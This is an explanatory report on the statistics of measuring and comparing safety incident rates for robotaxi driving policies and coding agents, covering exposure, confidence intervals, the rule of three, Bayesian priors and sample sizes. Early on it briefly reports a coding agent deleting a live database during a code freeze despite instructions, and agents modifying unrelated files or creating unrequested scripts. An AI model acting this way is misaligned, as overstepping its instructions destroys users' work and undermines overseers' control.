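# Measuring how often a trained AI policy causes safety incidents, and how much data it takes to show a reduction

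## What is a safety incident rate, and how certain can it be?

A safety incident rate is a system's expected number of harmful or hazardous events per unit of use, such as injury crashes per million miles or deleted databases per thousand coding sessions. The systems in this report follow learned policies, which are rules, produced by training rather than written by a programmer, that map what a system observes to what it does.

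The driving software of a robotaxi is a policy that turns sensor readings into steering and braking. A coding agent is another example. It is a language model with tools for reading files and running commands in a software project. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes language models as the "policy cores" of such agents because they map instructions, retrieved documents and tool output to the next plan or tool call. Both kinds of policy usually work as intended but occasionally cause damage. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on code changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

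An *incident* is an event that meets a definition of harm or hazard fixed in advance. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which incidents are counted, measured in miles, hours, messages or episodes. An episode, or rollout, is one run of a policy from a starting condition to an end. The *incident rate* is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure, under stated conditions of use. Dividing the number of incidents counted by the exposure gives an estimate of this rate. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as an incident and what counts as exposure.

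### What counts, per what, and where

The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Per million of those miles, it reports 0.67 crashes with any reported injury, 0.29 in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, 0.05 in which an airbag went off in the Waymo car itself, and 0.01 with a serious injury or death. The highest of these rates is more than fifty times the lowest, though all four cover the same cars and miles.

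Some definitions of a safety incident are wider. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The legal definition of a crash, restated in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), covers any physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in any property damage, injury or death. Until a 2025 amendment raised the reporting threshold, scraping a car's underside on the way into a parking lot counted as a reportable crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed 736 reported crashes on public roads and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them, according to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

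Coding agents show an even wider spread. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents working on system tasks created scripts nobody had asked for in up to 79% of runs. On file-management tasks, agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs. They broke the signature of a public interface in fewer than 5% of runs in almost every setting. Someone has to decide whether an unrequested test script counts as a safety incident, preferably before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose a definition that gives the rate one wanted.

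The rate also depends on the unit counted, which is easy to get wrong. US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes in 2022, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. In an example from Waymo, two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other, which is one crash in 200 miles. A robotaxi goes 100 miles and hits somebody else's car, which is one crash in 100 miles. The robotaxi looks twice as dangerous, even though it and the two human drivers each crashed once in 100 miles.

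For code, *SWE-chat* (2026) counts security vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines. The rate was 0.12 for commits written by people alone, 0.15 for commits that a person and an agent wrote together, and 0.47 for "vibe coding", where the agent writes the code and the person mostly accepts it. Per line, vibe coding therefore introduced nearly four times as many vulnerabilities as people working alone. If, hypothetically, it also produced four times as many lines in a working day, it would introduce about 16 times as many vulnerabilities per day.

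A safety incident rate also depends on the conditions of use. The human benchmark that Waymo uses for any-injury crashes is 1.95 crashed vehicles per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If a fleet moved its miles from Phoenix to San Francisco, its rate could rise with no change in the policy. None of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow, so the data can't support claims about driving in snow. For coding agents, the conditions include the surrounding program that gives the model its tools. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* found that the same model behaved very differently in different programs. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that exposure and deployment conditions are part of the claim itself, not corrections to add later. That seems right, because a rate of 0.67 per million miles means little unless the reader knows which event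 was counted, who drove the miles and on which streets.

### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

Public catalogs of AI failures are growing, but even a carefully made one may not show how often failures happen. For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from vulnerability advisories to court records. They found 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates, and published 487 records in September 2026. They write that the registry does not support estimates of failure rates.

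One reason is that the denominator is missing, because nobody recorded how many agent runs took place over the same years, including the great majority in which nothing went wrong. The other reason is that the numerator depends on who publishes. In the registry, 285 records come from research demonstrations or from researchers and vendors disclosing a flaw, and only 5 of those involved harm to a real party. Another 202 come from attacks in the wild or from failures with no attacker, and 179 of those involved real harm. The overall share with real harm, 38%, therefore mostly reflects how many records come from each group.

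Kumar and colleagues show how much such shares depend on which sources are included. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved real harm. That share rises to 31% without the website that supplied the most records, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Real harm also appears in 8% of the registry's records on simple assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous systems. But the mix of sources changes along with the autonomy, so this pattern does not show that autonomy raises the risk.

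A second catalog shows why incident counts need a denominator. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), coding agents account for 67 of 199 incidents, more than any other setting, which makes them look the most dangerous. But about half of all tool calls through Anthropic's public programming interface come from software engineering, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls*. If that share held for the whole industry, coding agents would have a third of the incidents and half of the tool calls, so they would have about half as many incidents per tool call as all other agents combined. This estimate is too unreliable to quote, because one company's traffic is a poor proxy for the industry's and a tool call may be the wrong unit.

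Counts over time mislead in the same way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI usage with an index of recorded incidents and finds that usage is rising substantially faster. That would mean incidents per use are falling even as the number of incidents grows. The incident index combines real harms, thwarted misuse and lawsuits, and the usage index relies heavily on consumer products, so I would trust only the direction of this trend, not its size.

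*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates the amount of use with "exposure proxies" and divides incident counts by them. It also corrects for late reports and surges of media attention. Only robotaxi operators know their exact mileage, and NHTSA does not require them to report it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with more crashes may have driven many more miles. In May 2026 the agency declined to add fleet mileage to the reports, saying that they exist to flag possible defects and that more data would add to the burden. Without mileage, the IIHS study could not compute crash rates for the robotaxi companies Cruise and Zoox, although it found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox.

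### Two models for counting

Even when the definition is settled and the exposure is known, the count depends partly on chance. Two standard models describe how much.

The binomial model suits policies that run in episodes. If a policy runs n episodes, each with the same probability p of containing an incident, the probability that exactly k episodes contain one is C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of n. The number of episodes with an incident has mean np and variance np(1 − p).

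The Poisson model suits continuous exposure such as miles. With a rate λ and an exposure T, the probability of exactly k incidents is e^(−λT) · (λT)^k / k!, and both the expected count and the variance equal λT. The model is the limit of the binomial as the miles are divided into ever smaller pieces, each with an ever smaller chance of an incident. For rare events, the two models give nearly the same results. If a coding agent runs 10,000 tasks with a 0.1% chance of an incident in each, the expected count is 10 under either model, and the standard deviation is 3.161 under the binomial and 3.162 under the Poisson.

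Both models assume that incidents are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely, and that the rate is constant. Both assumptions can fail in real use. A faulty update can cause a cluster of incidents, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the formulas give, and the rate can change as developers keep changing the policy. Ordinary variation between, say, day and night is less of a problem, because the sum of independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count. The estimate is then an average over the mix of driving that took place, and it does not apply to a different mix.

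### Ten incidents in 20 million miles

Take a fleet with 10 incidents in 20 million miles. The estimated rate is 0.5 per million. How far off could it be?

Uncertainty in a rate is usually reported as a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would cover the true rate in 95% of repetitions. The exact Poisson version, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates, excludes true rates that would make the observed count surprisingly high or low. Ten or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time if the expected count were 4.80, and ten or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 18.39. Dividing both limits by 20 million miles gives an interval from 0.24 to 0.92 incidents per million miles. The interval extends further above the observed rate than below it because a count cannot fall below zero.

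*Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, gives the method that the US National Center for Health Statistics uses to calculate confidence limits for death rates. For a count of 10, the lower 95% limit is the inverse gamma function at 0.025 with shape 10, and the upper limit is the same function at 0.975 with shape 11. Anyone can calculate both in a spreadsheet.

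The incident rate is uncertain even though the fleet operator counted every incident, because the same policy on the same streets could have produced a different number. Ten crashes could easily have been seven or fourteen. Kochanek and colleagues treat deaths, which the authorities also count in full, the same way. They regard the observed number as one of many that could have arisen under the same circumstances. The interval covers only this random variation, not errors from incidents that somebody missed or counted falsely.

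### The square-root rule

A Poisson count with expected value μ has a standard deviation of √μ. Dividing both by the exposure T turns them into rates, and T cancels in the relative error, which is (√μ / T) ÷ (μ / T) = 1/√μ. In practice, the observed count k replaces μ, and a 95% interval is roughly ±1.96/√k relative to the estimated rate. An interval of ±20% therefore requires (1.96 / 0.20)², or about 96 incidents. Halving the error to 10% takes four times as many, about 384.

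| Incidents observed | Relative standard error | Exact 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.27 to 2.56 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.48 to 1.84 |
| 25 | 20% | 0.65 to 1.48 |
| 96 | 10% | 0.81 to 1.22 |
| 384 | 5% | 0.90 to 1.11 |

The precision of an incident rate depends on the number of incidents, and more use improves it only by producing more incidents. A rate based on ten incidents has the same relative uncertainty whether they occurred over 20 million miles or 20 billion. For this reason, the National Center for Health Statistics prints an asterisk in place of any death rate based on fewer than 10 deaths (fewer than 20 before the 2023 data), however large the population.

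Rates are less certain for rarer incidents, even within a single fleet. Waymo's published figures imply about 182 crashes with any injury and 3 with a serious injury or death over 271.3 million miles. The rate of injury crashes is known to within about 15%, but the range for the rate of serious or fatal crashes runs from about a fifth of the estimate to almost three times it. Safer policies are therefore harder to measure. A policy with 0.5 incidents per million miles must drive 192 million miles to produce 96 incidents, and a policy with a tenth of that rate must drive 1.92 billion.

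Most people want a comparison more than a rate. The *rate ratio* is the new rate divided by the old one or by a benchmark, so 0.5 means the rate has halved. Its relative error is roughly √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂), where k₁ and k₂ are the two incident counts, so the smaller count contributes more of the error. For example, Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 1.649 per million miles. If the benchmark came from 100 million miles of driving, or about 165 crashes, the relative error would be about 19%. With the full 17.8 billion miles, or about 29,000 crashes, it is about 17%. The extra human driving barely reduces the error because most of it comes from Waymo's small crash count.

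*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects a reduction of a given size if the reduction is real. Suppose the old rate is known to be 0.5 incidents per million miles and a new version of the policy halves it. Over 20 million miles, the new version would have 5 incidents on average, compared with 10 for the old one. The exact 95% interval excludes the old rate only if the new version has 3 incidents or fewer. The probability of that is 27%, so the study has only 27% power to detect the halving.

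## What does it prove if no incident has occurred?

Many tests of a learned policy end without an incident. The square-root rule can't be used then, because 1/√k is undefined when k is zero. Such a test still puts an upper limit on the incident rate, though the limit is often higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

Under the binomial model, the probability of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability of an incident in each episode. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of a clean run has fallen to 5%:

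(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It also works for miles or hours, with the exposure T in place of n. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, derive the same bound for automated driving and calculate the price of more confidence: at 99.99%, the 3 becomes 9.2. (The intervals in the previous section left 2.5% on each side, which would give 3.7/n. A count of zero has no lower limit to find, so the whole 5% can go on the upper side.)

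After 2,000 episodes without an incident, the exact 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 1.497 per thousand episodes, and the rule of three gives 1.5. A policy with that rate would average about three incidents in 2,000 episodes, and would have none in about one test in twenty.

| True rate | Expected incidents in 2,000 episodes | Chance of a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per thousand | 6 | 0.2% |
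| 1.5 per thousand | 3 | 5% |
| 1 per thousand | 2 | 14% |
| 0.5 per thousand | 1 | 37% |
| 0.1 per thousand | 0.2 | 82% |

With zero incidents, the estimated rate is zero whether the test had 20 episodes or 2,000, but the upper bound on the rate falls as the number of episodes grows. If a coding agent had no incidents in 2,000 test episodes and then handled 100,000 tasks a day, the test result would still be compatible with 150 incidents a day.

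A test with no failures also does little to distinguish a fairly safe policy from a perfect one, because both can produce the same result. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proves that a system with failure probability p has at least a 13.5% chance of passing 1/p trials without failing. When failures are rare, the chance is closer to 37%, as in the fourth row of the table.

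The bound holds only if the episodes are independent and resemble normal use. Running 20 scenarios 100 times each gives weaker evidence than running 2,000 different ones. The grader must also catch any incident that occurs. If it catches only half of them, the bound after 2,000 episodes with no detected incidents doubles to 3 per thousand.

### Where testing runs out

By the rule of three, showing that an incident rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 episodes without an incident. A developer can run that many for a coding agent. The most often quoted safety requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and showing that an airliner meets it would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. The requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30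 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

Also in 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, described what testing at this level would involve. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and cost rarely allows more than ten copies. One failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

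Programmers fix bugs during testing, but extrapolating that improvement doesn't necessarily avoid a long wait. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over its first six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

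Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different calculation. They asked how long a system that has not yet failed is likely to keep working. If an observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of another million. An even chance of a billion more hours requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

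The problem is milder for cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that robotaxis do no worse takes 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death, which is the figure a well-known RAND Corporation study gives. Waymo's whole fleet had driven slightly less than that by the end of June 2026. Showing that robotaxis are a hundred times safer would take 27 billion miles without a death.

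Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the lowest failure probability a test can support depends on how much testing is feasible, and that it falls as computers get faster. Readers had often taken the 1993 argument to set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. The 2011 paper adds that once simulation makes long tests practical, the main doubt shifts from the length of the test to whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct.

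### Counting what was known before the test

These calculations leave out anything known before the test. The assessor, who decides whether a system is safe enough, may already have seen simulation results or a proof that the emergency brake works as designed. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence. The assessor states a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible incident rates, and updates it with the test results to get a *posterior*.

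Suppose a policy's incident rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 episodes. The probability of seeing no incidents in 2,000 episodes is 13.5% in the first case and 98% in the second, so an incident-free test multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 7. An assessor who started at even odds is now 88% confident in the lower rate, and one who started at 90% is now 98.5% confident. The second assessor needs fewer incident-free episodes to reach any given level of confidence.

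A full prior requires a probability for every possible rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed, so people usually choose a curve that makes the mathematics easy. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns that when a test yields few failures or none, the conclusion can depend heavily on the choice of curve.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how heavily the conclusion can depend on the prior. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a piece of safety software has to work correctly 4,602 times in a row to give 99% confidence that its next 46 uses will also succeed. They then kept only the prior's total probability in each of three ranges and assumed the least favorable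 arrangement within each range. The same claim then required 46,861 uses without a failure, about ten times as many, because it no longer relied on the uniform prior's shape within each range, for which there was no evidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assuming the worst about everything the assessor cannot justify is the principle of *conservative Bayesian inference*. Earlier versions covered only tests without failures. Zhao and colleagues extended it to tests with a few failures in their 2019 paper, and gave a fuller account in 2020 (Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). Their main example is the probability x that an autonomous car has a fatal accident in any given mile. The assessor has to commit to only two statements about it:

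Pr(x ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(x ≥ p_l) = 1

Here ε is the rate the developers were aiming for, and θ is the assessor's confidence before road testing that they achieved it. The last number, p_l, is the lowest the rate can be, because even perfect driving software cannot prevent every fatal tire or engine failure.

Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The assessor wants to claim that x is at most some bound b, which is less strict than the goal. The theorem identifies the prior that gives this claim the least support after n miles and k deaths. That prior puts probability θ on one rate that meets the goal and 1 − θ on another that is too high for the claim to be true.

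If nobody has died, the two rates are ε and b (strictly, a hair above b). In this worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, which makes a clean record as unlikely as possible for a good car. A car that fails the claim only just fails it, which makes a clean record as likely as possible for a bad one. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

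Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives the clean miles needed, to a very close approximation:

n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (b − ε)

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the claim is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, so b is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The developers aimed for a car a hundred times safer, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded, the logarithm is ln(19/9) = 0.747, and dividing by b − ε gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million needed without a prior. With only 10% prior confidence, the car needs 476 million miles.

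The same formula gives the other rows of this table. The last column is the confidence the assessor can claim after 69 million miles without an incident.

| Prior confidence that the goal was met (θ) | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after 69 million clean miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 19% |
| 50% | 273 million | 68% |
| 80% | 144 million | 89% |
| 90% | 69 million | 95% |
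| 95% | 0 | 98% |

So the method reduces the driving needed only for an assessor who already thinks it more likely than not that the car is a hundred times safer than a human. An assessor who starts at 95% confidence needs no driving, because they already believe the claim. In every row, the 69 million miles roughly double the odds that the claim is true, which raises 90% confidence to about 95% but 10% confidence to less than 20%.

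Under this method, the assessor can also never claim a rate below ε, however many miles the car drives without an incident, because the two statements give no reason to believe the rate is that low.

Less extreme requirements take a manageable number of miles to test. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that a system meets a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 miles needs about 830 miles without a failure to support a claim of at most 1 in 1,000, compared with about 3,000 by the rule of three. The same arithmetic applies to episodes of a coding agent.

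### The cost of one death

Suppose the car kills someone just after driving 69 million miles without a death. The company finds no design fault, attributes the death to bad luck and wants to make the same claim again. Without a prior, one death raises the distance needed from 275 million miles to 435 million. Under the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, with the floor p_l set to their value of 10⁻¹⁵, the company needs about 1.49 billion further miles without another death, more than twenty times what the car had driven.

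This happens because the worst-case prior changes with the data. After a death, the least favorable assumption about a good car is that it is almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would hardly ever have killed anyone, so under this assumption the death is very strong evidence that the car is not good.

The distance therefore depends on the floor, which is uncomfortable because the floor is a guess about freak hardware failures. It made no difference while the record was clean. If the floor is 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the further distance drops from 1.49 billion miles to about 850 million, and if it is zero, no amount of driving is enough.

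After a death, a company with a longer clean record can need more additional miles to restore its claim, because that claim was stronger. By the same theorem, a death after 10 billion clean miles would require about 60 billion more. The additional distance settles at 1/ε, or about 9.2 billion miles, only for records far beyond 100 billion miles.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a case in which a safety monitor fails once. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real one. Before seeing the failure, the assessor is 90% confident that the sum of the two failure probabilities meets the goal, and certain that it is above some tiny floor.

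After a failure, a finite number of correct decisions will restore the assessor's confidence if the log records only that a failure occurred, but no number will be enough if it also records which kind. This is because nothing the assessor has stated rules out the possibility that a good monitor never makes that particular mistake. The less informative log therefore leads to the more favorable conclusion, even though the assessor used it cautiously. Setting a separate floor for each kind of failure would fix this, but it requires evidence about each kind.

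### Where the prior confidence comes from

In the example, the case for driving 69 million miles instead of 275 million depends entirely on the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a figure could come from the record of similar systems, the verification of simple backup systems, or simulation.

The record of similar systems is unlikely to be long enough to show that a new one is safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, an assessor with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). That probability reaches 90% after eight uses, all successful. But a success here means a car with about one death in 9 billion miles, and confirming even one success by driving would take 27 billion miles without a death. They add that most claims for particular methods of building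 software have little evidence behind them.

Backup systems are more promising. A simple device that brings the car to a safe stop need not use machine learning, so engineers can check it by conventional methods. Multiplying the failure rates of the driving software and the backup gives the rate at which both fail only if the backup is no more likely to fail in situations where the driving software fails. In that case, if the software fails once in a million decisions and the backup misses one failure in a thousand, they fail together once in a billion decisions. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

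Neural networks also tend to fail together. Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting weights, and the errors of even the most different networks had a correlation of about 0.6. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. A simple braking device probably has less in common with a learned driver than two neural networks have with each other, but that still has to be shown. Showing it is hard because failures of both at once are even rarer than failures of either.

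Simulation has a different problem, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving policy perfectly. A new policy might, once in 100 million times, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulated humans don't react to it as real ones would, the simulator will miss the crash, even though its record so far is flawless. (The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, and were arguing for their own formal safety rules as the alternative.)

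In 2019, Zhao and colleagues said that the problem of justifying strong enough priors was unsolved. The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad offers a more careful procedure but does not solve the problem. They recommend formal methods for eliciting probabilities from experts, like those used in nuclear risk assessment. They accept that the evidence may support several values, and in that case they advise repeating the calculation with each. For the car, an assessor who could defend any prior from 50% to 90% would have to report that 69 million clean miles give between 68% and 95% confidence.

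A company can also claim less at the beginning. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on releasing a system in stages, where each stage needs confidence only in a limited period ahead. Even without a strong prior, a fleet with a million clean miles has a 91% chance of another 100,000 under the formula t₀ / (t₀ + t). The company can start with a small fleet and expand it as clean miles accumulate. The public still carries some of the risk of the test, but much less than if the whole fleet had started at once.

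## How much data does it take to show that the rate has fallen?

A test without incidents puts an upper limit on a policy's incident rate, but it does not establish what the rate is, or whether it is lower than that of the previous version or of human drivers. Bounding a rate, estimating it to a given precision and showing a reduction are separate tasks, and one can take 40 times as much driving as another for the same cars and the same kind of incident.

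### The RAND study

The best-known figures come from *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It estimates how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive before their injuries or deaths could be compared with those of human drivers. Google's test fleet, which then had 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, which was too little driving for that comparison. The study's benchmark was the 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles.

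The cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this benchmark (see the calculation in the previous section).

By the square-root rule, estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for that many deaths to occur. This calculation uses the human rate only as a guess at the cars' rate.

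To show a reduction, Kalra and Paddock supposed that the cars' true rate λ₁ was 20% below the human rate λ₀, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars pass if the upper 95% confidence limit on their rate is below λ₀. The limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is a chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer. If the number of deaths comes out exactly as expected, the limit reaches λ₀ after

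n = λ₁ (1.645 / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

miles, which is about 5 billion. The cars would have about 43 deaths over that distance, and human drivers about 54.

But about half the time, the number of deaths will exceed its expected value by chance, and the cars will fail the test even though they are 20% safer. The 5-billion-mile test therefore has only 50% power. Raising the power to 80% requires replacing 1.645 in the formula with 1.645 + 0.842, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles.

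The same calculations for more frequent events give much shorter distances.

| Task | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound the rate at the human level, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% reduction with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

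In Kalra and Paddock's example, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Fleets have grown since, but a fleet driving 5 million miles a week would still need more than 40 years. Waymo does not yet report deaths as a separate category, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

Smaller reductions in the death rate take more miles to show. A 5% reduction would take 215 billion miles. For large reductions, the formula is unreliable. It gives 70 million miles for a 90% reduction, which is too few, since even a car with no deaths would need 275 million. The formula uses a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 events are expected, and a car that safe would be expected to have fewer than one death in 70 million miles. The previous section's test, which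 allows at most one death in 435 million miles, is a better guide. A car 90% safer than human drivers has a 92% chance of passing it, but a fleet of 100 cars would still need 20 years to drive that far.

Young (2020) was more optimistic in *Automated Driving System Safety*, calculating that fleets in California, the United States and China needed only millions of miles to validate a "Vision Zero" target for fatal crashes with 95% confidence. The requirement depends strongly on the benchmark, and Sweden needed 1.9 billion miles because its roads were already so safe. "Millions" can also mean hundreds of millions. Showing from driving alone that the death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles takes at least 275 million miles.

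Another objection is that the RAND study considers only the evidence from driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would develop a car without abundant precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. The Bayesian methods in the previous section address that question.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

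Kalra and Paddock compared the cars' rate with a fixed number, but a developer who compares a new version of a policy with the old one has to estimate both rates.

Suppose each version runs for the same exposure n, with true rates λ₀ for the old version and λ₁ for the new one. The expected counts are nλ₀ and nλ₁. It is easiest to work with the logarithm of the rate ratio, because a small relative error in the ratio is almost the same as an absolute error in its logarithm. The first section's formula for the relative error of a rate ratio therefore also gives the standard error of the log ratio:

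SE = √(1/(nλ₀) + 1/(nλ₁))

A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a difference if the observed log ratio is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This multiplier is called z_α/2. For 80% power, the true log ratio has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, so that four results in five fall beyond the threshold. This second multiplier is z_β. Setting |ln(λ₁/λ₀)| equal to (z_α/2 + z_β) · SE and solving for n gives

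n per policy = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (1/λ₀ + 1/λ₁) / (ln(λ₁/λ₀))²

Suppose a coding agent has an incident in 1 of every 1,000 episodes and the new version halves that rate. The square of the summed multipliers is 7.85, the reciprocals of the two rates add up to 3,000, and the squared logarithm of one half is 0.48. Each version therefore has to run about 49,000 episodes. Over that many episodes, the old version has 49 incidents on average and the new one has 24.5.

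| Reduction | Expected incidents, old and new | Exposure per policy if the old rate is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 355 and 284 | 355,000 | 35.5 million | 3.55 billion |
| 50% | 49 and 25 | 49,000 | 4.9 million | 490 million |
| 90% | 16 and 1.6 | 16,300 | 1.63 million | 163 million |

The total is twice as large because both versions have to run. Within each row, the number of incidents stays the same and only the time it takes to collect them changes. A 20% cut takes seven times as much data as a halving, and a 10% cut takes about 1,490 expected baseline incidents, four times as many as a 20% cut. Raising the power from 80% to 90% adds about a third to any of these figures. The figures also assume that the developer analyzes the data only once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Repeated looks produce more false alarms.

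*Do more observations bring more information in rare events? (2025)* found a similar pattern in simulations of tests for a link between a rare event and another variable. With the number of events fixed, the power of two standard tests stayed between 50% and 60% as the number of observations grew. With 500 events, every test had 100% power.

The formula is a special case of one that Cundill and Alexander derived for medical trials in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* (2015). Their version also covers incidents that come in clusters. If the count in a given period has mean μ and variance μ + μ²/k, where a smaller k means more clustering, then 1/μ + 1/k replaces 1/μ for each policy. Suppose a fleet averages 10 incidents a week, and faulty updates and bad weather make the weekly variance 30 instead of 10, so k = 5. If the new version has the same k, showing that the rate has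 halved takes more than 11 weeks of driving with each version, compared with about 5 if the incidents were independent.

### An exact test for small counts

If the new version has no incidents, the log ratio is undefined. In the 90% row of the table, this would happen in about one test in five. *Best estimator for bivariate Poisson regression (2021)* advises against estimating a rate ratio when one of the groups is likely to average less than one event.

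The *conditional binomial test* needs no logarithms. Suppose the two versions have equal exposure and 12 incidents between them. If their rates are equal, each incident is as likely to come from one version as from the other. The number that come from the new version then behaves like the number of heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin. (With unequal exposure, the chance of heads is the new version's share of the total.)

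If 10 of the 12 incidents come from the old version and 2 from the new one, we need the probability of two or fewer heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin, which is 79/4,096, or 1.9%. Doubling it for a two-sided test gives 3.9%, so the reduction is significant at the 5% level. If the new version had 3 incidents instead of 2, the two-sided probability would be 9.2%, which is not significant.

| Incidents with the old version | Most the new version can have for a significant reduction | Observed reduction |
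|---|---|---|
| 5 | no result is significant | – |
| 6 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 20 | 8 | 60% |
| 50 | 31 | 38% |
| 100 | 73 | 27% |

If the old version had five incidents or fewer, a comparison with equal exposure cannot show a reduction at this level, even if the new version had none. With ten incidents in the old version and none in the new, the data show only that the new rate is below about 45% of the old one (the upper end of a 95% interval).

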